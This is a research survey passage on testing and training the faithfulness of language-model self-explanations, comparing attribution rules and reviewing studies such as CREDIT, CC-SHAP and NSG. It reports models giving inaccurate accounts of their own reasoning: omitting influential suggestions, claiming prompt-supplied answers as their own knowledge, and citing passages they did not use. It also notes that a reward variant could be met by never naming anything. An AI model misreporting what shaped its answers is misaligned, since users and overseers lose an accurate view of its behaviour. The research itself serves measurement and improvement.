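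Part of a Shapley or Banzhaf ranking is guaranteed to survive a change of scale. If one passage raises v at least as much as another when added to any set that contains neither, it never ranks below the other on a new scale. C therefore stays above A and B, which both stay above D.

That guarantee does not hold when two reasonable versions of v order the sets differently. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* ranked training examples by their effect on a classifier's accuracy, and again by their effect on its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On a credit dataset, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was −0.47 for Shapley and 0.87 for Banzhaf. Banzhaf was usually more stable, but on another dataset its correlation was only 0.40, compared with 0.67 for Shapley. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*,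 found that reasonable changes to v moved 2% to 5% of training examples across a cut-off for discarding the lowest 10%.

### Matching the test to the wording

A bare list such as "A and C" could mean that each passage was necessary, that the two were enough, or that they mattered most. A full sentence usually makes a definite claim, and each claim has its own test:

| Wording | Suitable test | Result | Unsuitable test that would reject it |
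|---|---|---|---|
| "I would not have said this without C" | Remove C alone | True | Exact match with all positive Shapley scores |
| "A and C were enough" | Keep only A and C | True | Leave-one-out score of each passage |
| "Mostly C" | Shapley share above one half | True (2/3) | Exact match with all positive Banzhaf scores |
| "A or B gave me the name" | Pair score below zero | True | Leave-one-out score of each passage |

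The second claim shows how a mismatch can produce a false charge of unfaithfulness. "A and C were enough" is true, but under leave-one-out A would count as a false attribution, and a positive Shapley score for B would make the failure to mention B count as an omission. A mismatch can also make a false claim look faithful. "I would not have said this without A" is false, because B also names the director, but A's positive Shapley score would seem to confirm it.

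A researcher can test a claim of sufficiency without scoring single passages at all. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses two measures for this kind of test. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the highlighted text is missing, and sufficiency is the fall when only that text remains. A good explanation has a large first fall and a small second one. The film example gives these results:

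| Passages named | Answer lost without them | Answer kept with them alone |
|---|---|---|
| C | yes | no |
| A and C | yes | yes |
| A, B and C | yes | yes |
| A and B | yes | no |

All four explanations pass the first test, so it doesn't distinguish them. The second rejects "C" and "A and B". An explanation that names the whole context would always pass both tests, so a third should reject any explanation that names a superfluous passage. This rules out "A, B and C" and leaves "A and C".

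In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) uses sufficient sets in a related way, training a small network to choose which blocks of a context to keep and giving it full credit for covering any one sufficient set. The equivalent for self-explanations would be to accept either "A and C" or "B and C". In tests on small models with artificial records, Allchin planted several copies of the record that held the answer. Masking one copy changed nothing, but masking all the blocks except one still revealed which copies could supply the answer.

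Allchin also found a problem with tests of sufficiency. When an answer required following a chain of records and most of the chain was hidden, the model often just copied the only value left. A real model might likewise guess "Bergen" from C alone, and the explanation "C was enough" would then pass the test even though C does not mention the film.

Unnatural prompts are also a problem for sufficiency tests. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, erased the top-ranked words from film reviews. For an instruction-tuned model, 20% to 81% of the resulting texts were more unusual than nearly all the originals, depending on the ranking method. When a second model filled the gaps with fluent text, the figure was 1% to 11%.

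An omission is also a different fault from a false statement. A common test of the reasoning that models write before they answer adds a hint to the prompt, and calls the reasoning unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the reasoning does not mention it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that such reasoning may only be incomplete. When they sampled 16 pieces of reasoning per question instead of one, the chance that at least one mentioned a hint presented as a professor's suggestion rose to almost 90% for one model. It hardly rose for hints hidden in metadata or formatting. The result supports reporting omissions and false attributions separately, but omissions are still faults because a user normally sees only one explanation.

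The safest remedy is to ask the model for the claim that the test will check. Zhou and colleagues did this in training, where the correct line for an influential suggestion ended "I would not have given this answer without it". Their standard instruction asked more loosely for information that the answer "depends on". A stricter instruction that spelled out the removal test made little difference. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.04 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and did not improve for two other models. Loose wording was therefore not the main cause of the errors in that study. Most of its prompts contained a single piece of information, so the three scoring rules could not disagree on them.

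## Studies that remove one piece of information

When a prompt has only one removable segment s, the only marginal contribution of s is v({s}) − v(∅), so leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf all give s that score. Several studies of self-explanations use such prompts, so their results don't depend on which of the three scores is used.

The results still depend on what the researchers treat as fixed. If a prompt consists of a question and a hint, and only the hint can be removed, the hint gets full credit for any change in the answer. If the words of the question could be removed too, Shapley values would divide that credit between the hint and the words it depends on for its effect.

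### Whether a suggestion changed the answer

Zhou and colleagues label a piece of information by rerunning the model four times without it. Their labels are leave-one-out scores with two cut-offs. If the model originally gives the answer X that the piece supports, and c of the four reruns also give X, the piece scores 1 − c/4. It is labelled influential at 3/4 or above and non-influential at 1/4 or below. Only influence towards X counts, so a wrong suggestion that makes the model reconsider and correct itself is labelled non-influential even though it changed the answer.

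The largest test used 1,708 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, and TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Each model answered every question once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one, worded as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." Another language model judged whether two answers matched and whether the "RELIED ON:" line named the suggestion. In October 2026 the eleven frontier models in the test had balanced accuracies of 0.50 to 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. Six of them show the range:

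| Model | Named influential suggestions | Named non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most models almost always wrote "none", while GPT-5 mini named the suggestion about as often when it made no difference as when it did. At least 98.9% of responses had a readable line, so formatting does not explain the low scores. When the line named nothing, the rest of the response disclosed an influential suggestion in at most 3% of the cases the researchers checked.

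Influence was also rare. Each frontier model had between 126 and 396 influential cases among about 3,400 answers, so "none" was usually true, but the line failed in the influential cases, where users most needed it.

### Training a model on its own reruns

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models to report more accurately, in the last line of a response, what they had relied on. Their method, CREDIT, collects a model's answers to questions with added information, uses reruns instead of human annotators to label whether the model relied on that information, and rewrites only the last line to match the label. The model then trains on its own corrected responses.

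On a test set of 105 trivia questions with user suggestions, the results were:

| Model | Balanced accuracy before | After | Influential suggestions omitted after | Non-influential suggestions named after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 19% | 12% |

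Two more training runs of Qwen3-8B reached 0.87 and 0.90. On the 1,708 questions, which include misconceptions that the training data did not cover, the model reached 0.79. Training on the same lines in shuffled order left it at 0.50, so the gain came from the labels rather than practice with the format.

The score also depends on where the model acknowledges the influence. In a comparison run, Qwen3-8B learned to state in its reasoning that a suggestion was shaping its answer. Its reasoning then reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the final line, which is what the user sees, stayed at 0.50.

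For comparison with the figure of 0.86, a simple rule that assumes the model relied on the suggestion whenever its answer matches it already reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89, depending on the model and question set. The rule works because a model seldom gives the suggested wrong answer unless somebody suggests it. On correct suggestions, where the model may have known the answer anyway, the rule scores only 0.53 to 0.58 for the two Qwen models, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 for CREDIT. Among answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule can do no better than chance, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77 on the test set. This last comparison is the better measure of what the training added, because users can see for themselves whether an answer agrees with them.

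The skill transferred only partly to other sources. CREDIT's training data covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI. Qwen3-8B also improved on two sources outside that data, from 0.51 to 0.75 for a tag with a "verified" answer and from 0.68 to 0.79 for users who claimed to be experts. It barely improved for notes in the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model), from 0.62 to 0.63. A version trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting search results, falling from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user or no source at all.

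### When the model already knows the answer

After training, Qwen3-8B still made 339 errors in 2,121 scored responses across six sources of information. Human annotators examined 50 of its 142 false attributions and found that in 48 the model had credited information it did not need. In one example, a user asked how many houses there are in a game of Monopoly and suggested 32. The model answered 32 and wrote that it would not have done so without the suggestion, but it also answered 32 in all four reruns with the suggestion removed.

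This is duplication between the context and the model's memory. Suppose the memory, M, were a segment like any other, and either M or the suggestion s were enough for the answer. Then v would be 1 if at least one were present, and each would score 0 under leave-one-out and 1/2 under Shapley and Banzhaf, as with any two duplicates.

But researchers cannot remove M by editing the prompt, so every run includes it. They can measure only v({s, M}) and v({M}), which are both 1, so s scores 0 under all three rules. Shapley and Banzhaf therefore share credit between two passages that repeat each other but give none to a passage that repeats what is in the model's memory. Researchers who prefer these rules because they account for redundant sources get that benefit only for redundancy within the context.

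Whether the 48 errors count as errors depends on how the model's explanation is worded. The sentence that CREDIT taught the model, "I would not have given this answer without it", is false in the Monopoly case. An explanation that only cited "your suggestion" would be harder to reject, because the model may have taken the number from the prompt that time. Reruns show what the model usually does without the suggestion, but it can reach a particular answer in a different way. In two of the examined cases, three of the four reruns gave the same answer, yet the annotators noted that the model had deferred to the supplied information in its reasoning. In one of these, the model didn't recognise the phrase "Quality Vandal" and followed the search result.

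False attributions were also more common when the model recalled the answer less consistently. Among answers that agreed with non-influential information, the model wrongly credited the information 40% of the time if three of four reruns gave the answer, and 16% if all four did. This looks more like the model having some sense of how well it knows something than like random error. On 500 questions, asking the untrained model directly whether it knew the answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.66 on agreeing answers, even with the best possible cut-off, while CREDIT reached 0.80.

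Suggesting a wrong answer puts the model's memory in conflict with the suggestion. The untrained Qwen3-8B could answer 341 questions on its own, but got 64 of them (19%) wrong after a wrong suggestion. This measures which source the model follows when the two disagree, but it can't show which one supplied the answer when they agree. Questions about invented people and places, like those of Nematov and colleagues, avoid this problem.

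In 32 of the 50 omissions, the model made the reverse mistake and presented an answer taken from the prompt as its own knowledge. Asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, it answered Bobby Ewing in all four reruns without the user's suggestion. When the user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer but wrote "none" instead of citing the suggestion. Another 12 omissions concerned tags and system-prompt notes. In the remaining six, the label "influential" was doubtful. For example, the judge did not accept "rain" as a match for "raindrops", so it counted a suggestion the model hadn't needed as influential.

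### Training a model to predict its own ablation

A model can correctly report that a suggestion mattered only if it knows what it would have answered without the suggestion. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added a line such as "Hint: A", with a randomly chosen option, to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. One model answered the questions, and a second model, the explainer, had to predict whether removing the hint would change the first model's answer and what the new answer would be. They chose the questions so that the hint changed the answer about half the time.

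| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Both parts correct | New answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 35.3% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. After training, Qwen was much better at explaining Qwen than Llama was, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. A simpler explanation for this task is that a copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint largely by answering the question itself, while Llama has to guess which mistakes Qwen would make. The result shows that a model can learn to report the outcome of an ablation, but not that it can observe how the hint influenced its answer.

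The question given to the explainer specifies the text to remove, so the explainer predicts v for one ablation, and no scoring rule is involved. With several segments, one could train an explainer to predict v for any set of them and calculate leave-one-out, Shapley or Banzhaf scores from its predictions, but Li and colleagues tested only the single hint.

### Rewarding a model for mentioning what mattered

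Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns from a reward. They inserted either one word or a biased hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model attributes this to helpfulness. If Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model might decide that he wants to take the credit, and a faithful explanation should then mention "secretly". The reward is 1 if the insertion changed the decision and the explanation mentions it, or if the insertion didn't change the decision and the explanation doesn't mention it. Otherwise, the reward is 0.

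The measure of success was the correlation between influence and mention, which is 0 if the two are unrelated. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from near zero to 0.536 for inserted words and 0.664 for hints. For Qwen3-8B, it rose to 0.404 for inserted words and 0.607 for hints. A Llama model trained only on inserted words also showed a weak correlation of 0.178 on hints, but Qwen did not show this transfer.

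Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. These models learned to detect the influence but did not mention it in their explanations. Similarly, the Qwen model acknowledged suggestions only in its reasoning.

The gains are harder to interpret than those of CREDIT. The influence labels came from the model before training, and a word that changed its decision then may not change it after training. The paper states in one place that the evaluation uses the trained model's decisions, and in another that it uses the original decisions. It also reports the same two correlations for hints, 0.664 and 0.607, under both kinds of training, which may be a copying error. Zhou and colleagues avoided outdated labels by measuring influence again for each trained model.

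Balanced data seem important for this kind of reward. Cheah and colleagues made sure half of the insertions were influential. Zhou and colleagues tried a variant of the reward without this balance, and Qwen3-8B stayed at a balanced accuracy of 0.51. Most of the model's cases were non-influential, so it could earn most of the reward by never naming anything. The variant also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

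### Two pieces that disagree

The choice of rule starts to matter when a prompt contains two removable pieces. Zhou and colleagues paired a correct piece with a wrong one, such as a user's suggestion with a search result, and applied leave-one-out by removing each piece while keeping the other. On 500 questions, the untrained models scored 0.61 to 0.67. CREDIT raised the scores to 0.75–0.79, and adding two-piece prompts to the training gave 0.74 to 0.82.

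Suppose piece s supports the answer X, piece r supports Y, and the model answers X when it has both. Let v be 1 if the model answers X. Three cases are then likely:

| The model alone | v: neither | v: only s | v: only r | v: both | Leave-one-out score of s | Shapley and Banzhaf score of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know X | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knows X, but r alone changes its answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
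| Knows X, and r alone does not change it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rules disagree in the second case, where the model would answer X with neither r nor s, give a different answer with r alone, and answer X with both. Leave-one-out gives s a score of 1, while Shapley and Banzhaf give it 1/2 because s adds nothing when r is absent. With cut-offs of 3/4 and 1/4, the test excludes cases that score 1/2, so switching from leave-one-out to either of the other rules would remove these cases without reversing any verdict. If any positive score counted as influence, switching would change nothing.

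The second case is probably not very common. A wrong user suggestion overturned 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, 12% of Qwen3-14B's and 51% of the DeepSeek model's, though the DeepSeek model had far fewer correct answers to begin with. As a share of all questions, that is about 10% to 14%. If other sources mislead the models equally often, and s doesn't always win, the rules would disagree on a somewhat smaller share.

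Leave-one-out better matches the sentence that CREDIT teaches, "I would not have given this answer without it", because that sentence is true of s in the second case, given that r is in the prompt. A user might still want to know that the model had the right answer all along, which neither a full score nor a half score shows.

Shapley or Banzhaf values for these prompts would also have to score both pieces on the answer the model gave. If r were scored on its own answer, Y, it could get 1/2 just because it would have persuaded the model without s. A faithful explanation would then have to name a source whose answer the model had rejected.

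Because the two pieces always disagree, the test never includes two sources with the same answer. If it did, CREDIT's leave-one-out labels would train the model to write "none". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that pieces that matter only jointly require reruns with combinations removed. Even without such cases, the trained Qwen models named the influential piece only 8% to 9% of the time when it was another AI's answer.

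### Removing every word the model named

Madsen and colleagues had already avoided the problem of duplicates in 2024 by simultaneously removing every word that a model named as important. The list of words passed their test if the model could then no longer classify the text. They also tested explanations in which the model itself redacted the text, and others in which it edited the text so that its answer would change.

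The test covered five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and four tasks. Faithfulness depended on the model and the task. The largest Llama 2 model's lists of important words were faithful on the tasks about simple stories and about whether a text supports a statement, but not on film reviews, where the much smaller Mistral model did far better than any other.

This test applies leave-one-out to the listed words as a group. Suppose a review contains three words of praise, any one of which is enough for a positive verdict. A model that lists all three passes, although each word alone has a leave-one-out score of 0. A model that lists only two fails, because the third is still enough for a positive verdict. The Shapley and Banzhaf values for the group of two would both be 1/2, since the group changes the verdict only when the third word is absent, so the shorter list could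 pass under those rules. It should fail here because the model was instructed to list words without which the answer was impossible.

However, group removal cannot detect false attributions, because a model could redact a whole review and pass. Madsen and colleagues point this out and report that the models did not redact whole reviews.

### Ten documents and two citations

Faizan and Alharthi's system, ProvenAI, applies leave-one-out to single documents and compares the results with the model's citations. Its influence score gives 80% of the weight to the change in the answer's words and 20% to the change in its citations. ProvenAI labels a cited document "used" if its score reaches a threshold and a "hallucinated citation" otherwise. It labels uncited documents "uncited influential" or "low influence". In the example about Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood, eight of the ten documents reached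 the threshold, but one of the two cited documents did not. The researchers switched off this ablation for the full benchmark because it would have needed eleven runs per question.

A document counts as influential if its score reaches the median of the ten scores, or a fixed minimum if the median is lower than that. At least half of the documents therefore normally count as influential, whatever the model did. In the example, eight documents reached the median, which is possible only if at least four scored exactly the median. If the rule had required a score above the median, those documents would have counted as having low influence. The finding of seven hidden influences therefore depends on the choice of threshold rule, even when influence is measured by leave-one-out.

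Shapley and Banzhaf scores would be very different from these leave-one-out scores. Let v be the similarity to the original output, so v(N) = 1. The average leave-one-out score was 0.97, so the ten scores sum to 9.7. Shapley values cannot sum to more than 1, because v is never negative, so their average would be at most 0.1. If smaller sets of documents also change nearly all of the wording, each Banzhaf value would be about 1/512. With a fixed cut-off such as 0.2, leave-one-out would probably mark nearly every document as influential, while Banzhaf would mark none. A median threshold would still flag about half the documents, but small differences in wording would determine which ones.

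The verdict that the citation was hallucinated is the one most worth checking under another scoring rule. If a second document also gave that director's nationality, the cited document could have a low leave-one-out score but a clearly positive Shapley value with a v that compares only the answers. If the model could give the nationality from its training alone, the document would score low under every rule.

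### Citations that follow planted words

A model's citations can also change while its answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues planted phrases from a model's answer in documents that the model had already cited for something else, and the model cited the altered documents 55% of the time. The researchers did not measure how often it would have cited those documents without the planted phrases.

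Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that control. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five passages per question, took four consecutive words from a sentence in its answer, and added them to a passage the model had not cited for that sentence. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of sentences on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets of questions about Wikipedia, and 2.9% on questions about web text. Without the added words, the rate was zero because the prompt was identical to the original.

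The control made a large difference for passages that the answer had already cited elsewhere. The model cited all of these passages somewhere in its answer before planting and 79% to 90% of them afterward, so planting lowered the rate. Without the control, the 79% to 90% rate would have looked like strong evidence of unfaithful citation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence in question, the planted words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

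They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 points worse on the web questions. The test could reliably detect differences of about 7 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. But the agents could not run their own searches in this test, and they might cite differently when they can.

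Only the planted words differ between the two runs, so all three rules agree on how much those words affect the citation. The rules may still disagree on whether the new citation is faithful to the answer. In one example, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

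Nobody removed either passage to see whether the answer would change, so three cases are possible. If the model needed the article and could not have produced the answer from the four planted words, the article scores 1 and the cartoon 0 under every rule, so the new citation is false. If either passage alone was enough, both score 0 under leave-one-out and 1/2 under Shapley and Banzhaf, so the new citation is false under the first rule and true under the other two. If the model would have named the Joker actor without either passage, which is likely for such a famous film, both passages score 0 under every rule, and the original citation of the article was as unfaithful as the new one. Khan and Bhuyan also mention that the model may simply have been following its instruction to answer from the passages when it cited one that now contained the words.

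## Studies that use attribution profiles or prediction of behaviour

Studies that remove one piece of information test only that piece. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, instead scored every token of the prompt twice, once for its effect on the answer and once for its effect on the explanation. Their measure, CC-SHAP, is high if the same parts of the prompt influenced both.

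### How CC-SHAP works

1. Take the probability of the answer as v and estimate the Shapley value φⱼ of each prompt token j. For p tokens, the method samples 2p + 1 subsets.
2. Do the same for each token of the explanation.
3. Divide each score by the sum of the absolute values of all scores for the same output token, so that rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|. Negative scores stay negative.
4. Average these ratios over the tokens of the explanation, and over those of the answer if it has more than one. This leaves one profile for the answer and one for the explanation.
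5. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two profiles. It is 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Parcalabescu and Frank applied this to eleven open models, including Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-2, with 100 examples from each of five tasks. For explanations written after the answer, average scores ranged from −0.27 to 0.26, so even the best were far from 1. Chat versions usually scored higher than their base models, though Falcon was an exception. For example, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Mistral 7B scored −0.08 and its chat version 0.18. Model size made no clear difference.

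Parcalabescu and Frank also ran existing faithfulness tests on the same models and data. On the sentence task, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. They concluded that all these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because a model's answer and explanation can agree even if different internal processes produced them. They compared such tests to a police interrogation, which can catch a suspect in a contradiction but cannot prove that a consistent story is true.

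This objection is strong against explanations that describe steps of reasoning, but weaker against a claim about behaviour such as "I would not have given this answer without C", which an ablation can test directly.

CC-SHAP also never checks what the explanation says, a gap that *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) points out for attribution tests in general. If a model relied on a film review and then wrote "I ignored the review", its answer and its explanation could both depend heavily on the review, so the false explanation could get a high score.

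### Replacing Shapley with another rule

Parcalabescu and Frank justify their choice of Shapley values partly by the axioms, but the ratios from step 3 satisfy neither efficiency nor additivity. The ratios still satisfy symmetry and the null-segment axiom, but so do leave-one-out and Banzhaf scores. Banzhaf scores would also lose their merging property if they were divided in this way. Three duplicate segments would each have a ratio of 1/3. If two of them were joined, the joined segment and the remaining one would each have a ratio of 1/2, although the pair's ratios previously summed to 2/3.

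Losing efficiency does little harm here, because cosine similarity ignores the overall size of a profile. But it means that the axioms give no reason to prefer Shapley for this comparison. The choice still affects the result. In the film example, the answer needs C and either A or B. If we treat the explanation as a single output, the similarity depends on which passages the explanation itself needed:

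| The explanation needed | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Either A or B | undefined | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Leave-one-out would need no sampling, but it gives every passage a score of zero in the last row, so there is no profile to compare. Shapley and Banzhaf always produce a profile in such cases, but the profiles can match even when the answer and the explanation depend on the passages in different ways. If either of two passages was enough for the answer but the explanation needed both, each passage scores 1/2 in both profiles and the similarity is 1.

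### Training on the most influential word

An attribution rule can also supply the correct explanations for training. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (December 2025), Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka used leave-one-out for this purpose. They replaced each word of a text in turn with a redaction marker, measured how far the probability of the model's own classification fell, and selected the word that caused the largest fall. They then built explanations in three styles, which named the word, repeated the text with the word redacted, or replaced the word to change the classification.

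The researchers trained two versions of Tulu 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 of these explanations at a time. To test an explanation, they edited the text as it indicated and checked whether the model's classification changed. The results for tweets, which the models classified as positive or negative, were:

| Explanation style | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
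| Name the word | 12% | 30% | 14% | 26% |
| Redact the word | 10% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Replace the word | 17% | 24% | 30% | 60% |

Across three classification tasks, the score rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. Training the models on the correct classifications did not produce similar gains. On tweets, models trained to name influential words also became better at redacting and replacing them. The gains transferred less to other tasks. Training the larger model to name words in tweets raised its score by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on news topics, while gains from the other two styles hardly transferred.

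The explanations used for training scored little better than the trained models' 30%. Of the training explanations that named or redacted a word, only 34% passed the test for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. With two possible classifications, if removing some single word changes the result, removing the most influential one does too. These figures are therefore close to the highest possible score for naming one word, which the trained models nearly reached, since in about two thirds of the tweets no single word's removal changed the classification.

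Those tweets stayed in the training data, and the choice of rule matters for them. Suppose a model calls a tweet positive with probability 0.3 when the words "love", "great" and "finally" are removed. Restoring "love", "great" or both adds 0.4, and restoring "finally" always adds 0.1, so the full tweet has a probability of 0.8. Leave-one-out gives "finally" 0.1 and the other two words zero, so the model learns to name "finally". Shapley and Banzhaf would give "love" and "great" 0.2 each. Removing both of those words would change the classification, because the probability would fall to 0.4, whereas removing "finally" would only lower it to 0.7.

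The one-word test cannot detect this mistake, because it also removes one word at a time. The researchers also let the models name as many words as they liked, then removed all of those words at once. On this test, the smaller model's score rose from 22% to 45% after training, and the larger model's rose from 23% to 44%. The trained models did better at every list length from one to five words, so longer lists do not explain the gain. The models seem to have learned something more useful than the leave-one-out labels alone, but this may be knowledge of which words usually decide such texts, which would not require insight into their own behaviour.

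*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of what happens when the rule changes. It extends the idea behind CC-SHAP to more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models, using two attribution methods that need less computation than Shapley values. LIME fits a linear formula to random ablations, and a gradient method measures the model's sensitivity to each token. On a set of common-sense questions, the rank correlation between the profiles of the answer and the explanation averaged 0.18 under LIME and 0.42 under the gradient method for the larger model.

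For each question, Admoni and colleagues sampled five explanations and trained the model to prefer the one whose attribution profile best matched the answer's over the one whose profile matched worst. The gains carried over to other subjects but not to the other attribution method, so the models had learned to match a particular method's profiles. Shapley and Banzhaf scores are more alike than LIME and gradient scores, so gains from training on one might transfer better to the other. Researchers should test this before describing such a model as more faithful in general.

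### Extracts and rewritten texts

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three small models for the phrases that most influenced their classifications of food recalls and film reviews. They gave every token in those phrases a score of 1 and every other token a score of practically zero, then correlated this profile with human annotations and with scores based on gradients and attention weights. The phrases often agreed with the human annotations but did not fully follow the models' decision process.

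In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They describe an extract as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data. An extract that disagrees with gradient scores may still be correct, because gradients measure sensitivity to tiny changes, not the effect of removing a phrase. The entity-resolution study avoided this problem by comparing a model's self-explanations with each other.

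Randl and colleagues also had models rewrite a text to change their own classification of it. These rewrites often failed, but each one can be checked with a single run of the model. Sampling several varied attempts and keeping one that worked was on average 16 times as fast as SHAP. If a third of attempts succeed, six independent attempts will include at least one success 91% of the time. A successful rewrite proves that the change in wording matters, regardless of the scoring rule, but the original answer may also have depended on other things.

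Larger models are better at counterfactual self-explanation, according to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). When prompts guided the models with a rationale, the models' edits were smaller and closer to human judgement, but changed their decisions less often.

### Predicting the model's next answer

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February 2026, Mayne, Kang and colleagues dispense with attribution scores. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), puts a number on how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions:

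1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it predicts whether a patient has heart disease.
2. The researchers choose a related question, such as one about a patient who differs only in age.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts the answer to the related question.
4. The predictor tries again with the explanation.
5. The first model answers the related question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

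NSG is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means that the explanations make every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means that they do more harm than good. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five predictors. All 18 had a positive NSG, between 11.0% and 36.5%:

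| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car with failed brakes drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. NSG averaged 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where one Gemma model scored −30.4%.

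Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. An ideal predictor that always chose Qwen 3 32B's most frequent answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, more than twice the actual figure.

Madsen and colleagues had objected that people might predict a model's behaviour from their own knowledge of the world instead of the explanation. Measuring accuracy first without the explanation partly answers this objection. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These substitutes achieved 88% to 95% of the original NSG, depending on the model family. The models' own explanations outperformed them by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

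The researchers take this advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But most of the benefit came from explanations written without access to the model. These may describe the right factors because different models often use similar criteria. They may also reduce predictors' tendency to expect a change when the model's answer stays the same, an error made in 17% to 39% of such cases without an explanation and 12% to 20% with one. A positive NSG shows that explanations help prediction, but only the small advantage over substitutes is specific to self-explanation.

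The score also depends on the predictor. Explanations raised the weakest predictor's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points (34% of the possible improvement) and the strongest predictor's by 4.8 (23%). A Shapley value does not depend on a predictor, because it describes only the model being explained.

### Inputs that fit the same explanation

Nguyen and colleagues start from the explanation instead of the original question. They ask the model to write other inputs that could have the same explanation, have it answer them, and compare those answers with its original answer. An explanation is sufficient if the answers match. This test, which they call self-consistent sufficiency, works for free text as well as for lists of words or passages.

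They found that models' explanations were generally insufficient, even though the models themselves had written the alternative inputs. Larger and more accurate models did no better. The test has the usual weakness of sufficiency tests, since an explanation that repeats the whole input would pass. A model could also pass by writing alternatives almost identical to the original.

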